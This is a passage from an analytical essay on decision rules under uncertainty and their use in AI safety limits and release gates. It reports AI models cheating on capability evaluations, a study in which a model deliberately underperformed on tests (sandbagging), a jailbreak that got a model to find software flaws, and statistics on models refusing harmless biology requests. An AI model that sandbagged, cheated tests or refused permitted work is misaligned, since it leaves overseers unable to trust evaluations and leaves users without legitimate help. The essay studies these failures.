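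The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's optimism. Under this rule, with the penalty of 100, an agent chooses A if α is below 0.25, C if α is above 0.97, and B if α is in between. An agent that treats uncertainty asymmetrically also chooses B. If the penalty is heavy enough, then, a single, moderate attitude towards the whole outcome can lead to the same choice as optimism about one part and pessimism about the other. This is further evidence that the asymmetry needn't involve contradictory beliefs.

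However, Hurwicz's rule ignores everything between the best and the worst case, which is a serious weakness. Two AI models might have the same worst case, a catastrophe, and the same best case, great benefits. The rule gives them the same score even if nearly all the scenarios experts can describe for one end well and nearly all those for the other end badly.

Hurwicz showed that any decision rule, not just his own formula, must depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes if it meets four mild conditions. Preferences must be transitive, an option that is better in every state must be preferred, renaming the states must not change the ranking, and merging two states must not change it if neither option's outcome differs between them.

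Suppose one option yields (0, 0, 10) across three states and another yields (10, 10, 0). Each option yields the same amount in the first two states, so the agent can merge them. The options then become (0, 10) and (10, 0), which differ only in the names of the states. The agent must therefore be indifferent between getting 10 in one state and getting it in two. But (0, 10, 10) is never worse than (0, 0, 10) and is better in the middle state. An agent that prefers it for that reason contradicts the other conditions, which is why *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* describes them as "very close to inconsistency".

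Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a less drastic rule in 1989, which economists call *maxmin expected utility*. The agent considers a set of probability distributions, calculates each option's expected value under each one, and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Cohen and Hutter's agent with a mentor follows a version of this rule, and the first Bayesian guardrail applies the same worst-case reasoning only to harm.

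The rule can make an agent change its plans in a predictable way that leaves it worse off. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins a prize if it is yellow. The agent can add red or black as a second winning colour. Adding black gives a 2/3 chance of winning whatever the proportions. Adding red guarantees only a 1/3 chance, because there may be no yellow balls. The agent therefore plans to add black.

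Before the agent chooses, somebody offers to tell it whether the ball is yellow. If it learns that the ball isn't yellow, black could have any probability from 0 to 2/3, while red has at least 1/3. It then switches to red. Because it foresees this switch, it would pay not to be told.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, reject the view that ambiguity aversion is rational, partly because it can lead an agent to refuse free information and to be influenced by irrelevant sunk costs. An earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), also objects that what these models call "beliefs" has little to do with the ordinary concept. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that refusing free information can result from basic trade-offs when probabilities are unknown. An agent that expects information to make it abandon a good plan has a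 reason to avoid that information.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) change how the agent updates so that it keeps to its plan. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, the agent might discard the possibilities with few black balls, so that black remains the better choice. This removes the inconsistency, but two agents with the same evidence and different plans may then have different sets of probabilities. That is hard to accept if the sets represent beliefs, but easier if they are only tools for choosing.

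SafeOpt largely avoids the problem on the safety side. It never loosens a bound, so a certified setting stays certified and the algorithm gains nothing by skipping a free measurement. With a Bayesian guardrail, however, new evidence can make a theory that predicts harm credible again and block an action the guardrail used to allow.

### Small risks that add up

A limit on risk can also conflict with itself when an agent makes several choices. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) imagine two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. A person with a rifle believes that killing a deliberate attacker is right and killing an innocent person is always wrong, but doesn't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing.

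Suppose each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent, and the rifleman accepts up to a 5% risk of shooting an innocent person. He may shoot either skier but not both, because the probability that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%. If he judges each shot separately, he may shoot both with two bullets but not with a single bullet that hits them both, which is absurd. Counting that bullet as two choices doesn't help if the only available shot hits both skiers, since he then has just one choice.

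Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every absolute rule faces a problem when outcomes are uncertain. If the rule forbids any risk of a violation, it permits almost nothing. If it forbids only actions that are certain to violate it, it almost never applies. If it forbids only risks above some threshold, it can permit each of two actions but forbid doing both, even when neither affects the consequences of the other.

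A natural response is to share one risk budget among all the choices. Huemer objects, using the example of criminal trials. Suppose the budget is 5% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, or 1 in 20,000. A million convictions would still include about 50 innocent people, so even this very careful system would exceed the budget. If each juror had a personal budget, a jury whose members had served before might need 99% certainty to convict, while a new jury would need only 95%.

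Another response, by Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, limits the risk to each person instead of the total risk. Each skier then faces only a 4% risk of being wrongly killed, and the rifleman may shoot both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the problem returns when several actions threaten the same person. Huemer gives a more damaging example. Under a limit of 10% per person, a soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but he may destroy one of ten cities at random, killing a million innocent people, because each inhabitant faces only a 10% risk.

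Huemer's own solution gives violations a large but finite weight and multiplies it by their probability. If killing an innocent person counts as much as losing W lives, one shot saves 10 lives with an expected harm of 0.04 × W, and two shots save 20 with an expected harm of 0.08 × W. Both are justified when W is below 250, so the conflict disappears. But the limit is no longer absolute, because saving enough lives would justify an act certain to kill an innocent person.

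For a machine that learns from repeated trials, the shared budget works better than Huemer's example suggests. A designer can allow a total error probability of 5% and give trial number t a share proportional to 1/t². The shares are 3% for the first trial, 0.03% for the tenth and 0.0003% for the hundredth, and they never add up to more than 5%. With normally distributed errors, the margin only has to grow from 1.9 standard deviations to 3.4 and then 4.5 for those trials. The trials also reduce the standard deviation itself. The drone experiments use constant margins, so they don't solve the skier problem.

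Courts can't benefit from this in the same way, because evidence about one defendant is little help in judging the next. New AI models fall in between. What a company learned from its last model helps with the next, but the next has new abilities and may behave differently. If twelve companies each released four models a year, and every release carried an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 38%, even if every gate worked as intended. To keep the total at 1%, someone would have to divide that 1% among the companies, but the EU's code of practice leaves each developer to define its own levels of acceptable risk.

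## How the asymmetry fails: loopholes and paralysis

Small risks add up when an agent makes many choices. They also add up when an optimiser compares many options before making a single choice, because it favours options that look safer in the data than they are.

### Selection against a limit

Suppose 100 options each have a true cost just over the limit, and a test wrongly passes each one 5% of the time. On average, 5 of them will pass. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

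Now suppose each of these unsafe options has a higher expected reward than any safe one, as can happen when reward rises with risk. The asymmetric rule picks the certified option with the highest expected reward, so it picks an unsafe one 99.4% of the time, even though the test wrongly certifies only one unsafe option in 20.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect for estimates of value. In its example, which the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option will, on average, get 0.85 less than estimated. More data shrink this gap, but *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that the probability of being too optimistic does not vanish as the sample grows.

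Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, measured how often prediction errors led a simple rule to choose a strategy that exceeded a cost limit. They simulated treatments for sepsis, added errors to the predictions, and had the rule pick the strategy with the best predicted outcome among those whose predicted average cost was within budget. The true average cost of the chosen strategy was over budget in 4.6% of cases with 7 candidate strategies and in 8.0% with 21.

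The standard correction divides the allowed error probability among the options. The table uses a limit of 10, a standard error of 1 and a total error probability of 5%.

| Options tested | Margin, in standard errors | Highest estimate that passes | Chance that an option with a true cost of 7 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 8.36 | 91% |
| 100 | 3.29 | 6.71 | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.33 | 4.67 | 1% |

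Closing the loophole therefore shrinks the certified set. An option with a cost of 7 is well within the limit, but it almost never passes when there are a million others. To restore the margin to its original width, the designer would need 4 times as many measurements per option for 100 options and about 10.5 times as many for a million.

The margins in the proofs for SafeOpt and OptPess-LP cover every option at once, which is one reason they are so wide. An engineer who replaces them with two standard deviations loses that protection. The calculation also changes if the errors are not independent. If all 100 options share one error, a false pass happens only 5% of the time, but all 100 pass when it does.

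A developer can create the same problem by testing one candidate after another. HC-RLHF's held-out test allows up to a 10% chance of wrongly passing a single candidate that exceeds the safety limit. If a developer retrained after every failure and ran a fresh test each time, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of 20 candidates just over the limit would pass.

### Harms outside the limit

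A wider margin doesn't prevent harm that the limit doesn't measure, such as the instability of the drone whose only safety limit was a minimum tracking score. Tightening an incomplete limit can make things worse. Suppose a system can do up to 30 units of damage, of two kinds, and earns one unit of reward for each unit of damage. If the designer limits the first kind to 10 units, the system does 20 of the second, and lowering the limit to 5 raises that to 25.

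Optimism about goals favours unfamiliar options. If one of them achieves the objective in a way nobody considered, the safety limit probably doesn't cover the harm it does.

AI models often exploit loopholes. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that cheats appears to complete a difficult task but has instead exploited the task or its environment. In a rule-out evaluation, this error errs towards caution, because overestimating a model's ability triggers safeguards. The Institute warns that after release, a model that pursues its goal by unauthorised means may do harm, particularly where the stakes are high.

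Release gates have the same loophole. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability, and a fourth kind wouldn't trigger its thresholds. Cohen and Hutter's agent with a mentor avoids this loophole because it needs no list of harms, but it also avoids new kinds of success, which moves it towards paralysis.

### Tests that a model can influence

An AI model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A drone's sensor, by contrast, makes the same errors whether or not the drone is about to pass its test. Sandbagging defeats a rule-out evaluation because a low score lets the developer go ahead without further safeguards.

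In the earlier example of a knowledge test, a failure lowered the probability of danger from 20% to 0.3%. If half of all dangerous models fail the test on purpose, a failure lowers it only to 12%. Repeating the test doesn't help if those models fail it every time. Statistical margins don't cover this error either, because they allow only for chance.

*Propensities Please* (2026) shows how strongly an incentive can affect a model's scores. The researchers attached a note to each of a set of ordinary data-analysis questions, saying it was part of a test for dangerous capabilities, and the model underperformed on 43% of them. After they trained the model on synthetic documents that taught it that the test had real consequences and that high scores would be penalised, it underperformed on 96%. The researchers created this incentive themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary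 training produces one.

Evidence from normal testing is mixed. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports growing evidence that sandbagging already occurs. But *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that when the UK institute checked its own past test runs, across many models and tasks, it found no sandbagging, only some awareness of being tested and some partial refusals. The institute's detection methods worked less well on a larger model and a harder task, so these results are much less reassuring about the next generation of models than about the runs it checked.

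### Limits that the developer can rewrite

A developer that sets its own limits can change them when they start to constrain it, as Anthropic did in its 2026 policy rewrite. It can also keep the wording and choose a more convenient interpretation, which selects against the limit in the same way as choosing among options. Suppose a company can reasonably read a threshold in four ways, and a model that is actually over the threshold has an independent 20% chance of appearing to fall below it under each reading. If the company chooses its reading after seeing the results, it has a 59% chance of finding one that lets it proceed.

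Revising a limit is not a loophole when new evidence justifies the change, even if the company also profits. For example, the company may learn that a harm is smaller than it feared, or find a more accurate way to detect it. A revision is harder to trust when the company has learned only how much the limit costs.

Developers are also helping to write the standards that others might use to judge them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which the company is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. These criteria are sensible, and the industry had no agreed scale before, but each one leaves room for judgement, and the drafters include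 companies whose models would be scored. Anthropic itself argues that the rules should eventually be part of strong regulation.

### How pessimism rules out everything

A designer can respond to each of these loopholes with a stricter rule, but if the rules are strict enough, no option can be certified as safe. The simplest case is a system with no certified starting point. SafeOpt failed to start in 30% of test runs even with the correct norm bound. In Kim and Jang's simulation of maintenance scheduling, no schedule passed at a tight budget until the planner tolerated a 13% chance of exceeding it. With a stricter test based on the average of the worst cases, none passed until the tolerance reached 30%.

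Kim and Jang regard such a refusal as useful because it shows that the budget is infeasible at the chosen tolerance. That holds when the cost estimates are good, but when they are poor, an empty certified set may mean only that no option has yet been shown to be safe. *Constrained Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization through Optimistic Constraints Estimation* (2024) can distinguish the two cases because its method is optimistic about constraints. The method declares a problem infeasible only when every option fails even on the most favourable estimate. However, it also tries options that turn out to break the constraints, and its bound on the total violation grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of trials.

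Long horizons also lead to paralysis, because the margins grow with them. Kim and Jang give an example with two stages, each with a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The total exceeds 1 with probability 1/4 if the stages are independent, but with probability 1/2 if a single coin toss decides both. The average total is 1 in both cases, and each stage looks the same on its own.

Now take 100 steps whose costs each have a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the total is 10 if the costs are independent and 100 if they all move together, so a margin of 1.645 standard deviations is about 16 in the first case and 165 in the second. With a slack of 100, a planner who knows that the costs are independent can go ahead, but one who doesn't know has to assume that they all move together and stop.

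Pessimism about the shape of the distribution has a similar effect. Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, and it requires a margin of 7 standard deviations to keep the chance of a violation at 2%. A normal distribution requires only 2.05. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) trained simulated agents with the more cautious formula, and in 82 of 90 runs the final violation rate was below 2%. It was often well below, which reduced the agents' reward somewhat. But according to the paper, assuming a normal distribution, as many researchers do, underestimates the risk.

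Some limits are too strict to test. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) explains that no method can use N samples to guarantee with high confidence a violation rate of 1/N or less without much stronger assumptions about the distribution. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million independent trials with no failure.

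Finally, there may be no safe way to do nothing. Suppose a hospital forbids any course of action that might carry more than a 1% risk of death. A treatment carries a risk of between 0.5% and 2%, and leaving the disease untreated carries a risk of 3%. The rule forbids both, although the treatment would be safer even if its risk were 2%. A drone in flight has the same problem, because it would crash if it switched off its motors.

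### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and philosophers have debated this kind of paralysis for decades in discussing the *precautionary principle*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums up as "better safe than sorry". The principle recommends measures against a possible harm even without proof that the harm will occur. One motive was asbestos, because by the time scientists had established its link to lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

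Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) criticizes the strong form of the precautionary principle, which places the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and requires regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely. He argues that this form "leads in no direction at all". In the cases that matter, every course creates some risk to health or the environment, including inaction and strict regulation, so the principle forbids them all. His Cato Institute article, *The Paralyzing Principle*, distinguishes the strong form from a weak one, which applies only to serious or irreversible damage and does not shift the burden of proof.

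The objection is correct about the hospital's rule and about any limit that applies to every option. It is weaker against a rule that specifies when to be cautious and what to do.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered such a rule in 2006, his Core Precautionary Principle. It recommends the option with the best worst case, but only under three conditions he adapted from John Rawls. The decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the alternatives must have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic. The rule doesn't apply if even the cautious option has an unacceptable worst case, so it doesn't forbid everything.

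The asymmetry meets only some of Gardiner's conditions. A company that expects "transformative benefits" from a model cares a lot about gains beyond the cautious minimum, so the second condition fails. The more optimistic the company is about its goals, the less this defence supports its pessimism about safety limits. To justify that pessimism, it would have to rely on the argument from irreversible harm instead.

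*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule or formula can capture precaution, and that a handful of different practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does.

Daniel Steel's book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* gives more guidance about what to do when precautions are themselves risky. Munthe's essay on the book reports that Steel sees the debate as revolving around a "dilemma objection", that the principle is either too weak to guide decisions or so strong that it forbids everything. Steel answers that the principle is a template with three blanks rather than a single principle. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists the blanks as a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. Two requirements govern how to fill them in. *Consistency* means that a version may not recommend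 against its own precaution. *Efficiency* means that, among precautions that pass the consistency test, it should prefer the cheaper ones.

Suppose a company adopts this version: withhold a model if releasing it could plausibly lead to a catastrophe. A critic replies that withholding it could also lead to a catastrophe, because attackers may obtain a similar model while defenders have none. If that is plausible too, the version also recommends against withholding the model, so it fails the consistency test. The company could then require stronger evidence of danger before withholding a model, or choose a milder precaution, such as releasing the model to vetted defenders first.

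This answers Sunstein's objection, because some version will usually pass. But it also gives opponents of any precaution an obvious strategy, which is to describe a plausible disaster that the precaution might cause. Steel's solution therefore requires an impartial judge of what is plausible, and a company that wants to release its model is poorly placed to be one.

Defenders of worst-case reasoning also need to justify it. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two justifications. The first is that we can't assign precise probabilities, so we should decide as if they were unfavourable. The second is that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when we know the probabilities. Under the first, caution should decrease as we gather data, while under the second, much of it should remain however much we learn.

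### Excessive refusal in language models

Language models show paralysis on a small scale when they refuse harmless requests. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three prompts about protein design, running each prompt five times per model. The prompts in a set asked for the same kind of task but involved a harmless human protein, a protein from a pathogen that needs careful handling, or one from a highly dangerous pathogen or toxin. On average, the models refused 20.0% of the harmless requests, but the rate varied enormously between models.

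| Model | Refused, harmless protein | Refused, highly dangerous source | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3 |

Kimi K2.6 refuses nearly every prompt and DeepSeek V3.2 almost none, so you can't tell much about how dangerous a prompt is from whether either model refuses it. Claude Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of pessimism without a benefit. It refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of them were harmless. It could not improve on the most dangerous group of prompts, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them.

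The last group is an imperfect measure of safety because its prompts describe legitimate research, so a refusal isn't always the right answer. The results also reflect each company's filters, not just the model. Even so, refusals do hinder researchers. Weidener and colleagues point out that one refusal can stop an automated research process. If each of five steps has an independent 20% chance of refusal, only about 33% of runs finish.

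Refusal is much rarer in everyday use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 100,000 ordinary chat prompts and found refusal rates of 2.3% for Beam, 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of those prompts may have been harmful, so the rates of excessive refusal may be lower. Excessive refusal is mainly a problem in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where harmless and dangerous requests look alike.

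When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it accepted that its safety classifiers would block many harmless requests in biology and cybersecurity. It set them to block almost all biology requests and sent those requests to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one independent tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another, Artificial Analysis, found that the weaker model took over on about 8% of a broader set of tasks. Claude Fable 5 itself rarely refused harmless prompts in the areas Anthropic tested, which suggests that the classifiers caused most of the blocking.

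Anthropic defended the choice by saying that the alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months. In August, the retrained biology classifier cut these handovers to the weaker model by about 85%, removing many false alarms. Fable 5 still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic considered dangerous. The delay had a commercial cost, though. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

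### What each remedy fixes and what it makes worse

| Remedy | Failure it treats | Failure it can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Independent test on fresh data | Selection against an estimated limit | Paralysis, since less data remain for the search |
| More data | Paralysis from wide margins | Harm during collection, and false confidence if the model underperforms |
| Staged exposure | Lack of a safe starting point, and some unnamed harms | Selection, since every stage is another chance to pass by luck |
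| A budget for risk | Paralysis from demanding zero risk | Redefinition, since someone can raise the number |
| Outside enforcement | Limits that developers rewrite | Excessive refusal |

Testing the chosen option on fresh data often allows a much smaller margin than correcting for every option considered. Suppose a developer sets aside half its data to test the one option it finally chooses. The standard error of that test is √2 times as large as with all the data, so the margin equals 2.33 of the original standard errors. Correcting for 100 options instead requires 3.29, and correcting for a million requires 5.33. However, the developer can use the reserved data only once, because trying another option on it after the first fails reintroduces selection. A fresh test also doesn't help against sandbagging or a harm that nobody measures.

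More data narrows the margins, but slowly. Kim and Jang applied their method to a health study with 349 participants and 17 possible policies for sending phone notifications. Covering all 17 at once meant allowing an error of about 10 percentage points, so a 20% limit on the rate of overruns guaranteed only that the rate would stay below about 30%. Reducing that error to 1 point would take about 33,000 participants. Trials of a dangerous AI capability may themselves create risk. And if a model fails tests on purpose, each additional test makes the developer more confident that it lacks a capability it actually has.

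Staged exposure can reveal harms that nobody thought to list, because a few users encounter them first. It works best for harms that are common and mild at first, because a small first stage, like a small held-out test, will probably miss rare harms. Stages can also reduce excessive refusal, since a company can relax its filters for people it has checked. For example, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access with more permissive biology safeguards.

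A risk budget replaces the unattainable goal of zero risk with a number that people can debate. Kim and Jang show how different tolerances for overruns affected outcomes in the sepsis simulation. Compared with the best strategy whose average cost was within the budget, a 2% tolerance lowered the share of patients discharged by 46 percentage points. The reduction was 27 points at a 20% tolerance and 9 points at 40%. Above 50%, the rule improved outcomes almost entirely by breaking the budget. Planners who see these figures will be tempted to raise the tolerance, and sometimes they will be right to, but the budget restrains a company only if someone else must agree to the increase.

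Outside enforcement provides that second party, but the export controls of June 2026 show its drawbacks. The US government applied them to Anthropic's models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws, with a working demonstration for one of them. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

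Anthropic said that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government's incentives are also lopsided. People blame officials for disasters they fail to prevent, but rarely for useful work that a filter blocks. Requiring enforcers to publish their false alarms along with the harms they missed would make them accountable for both.
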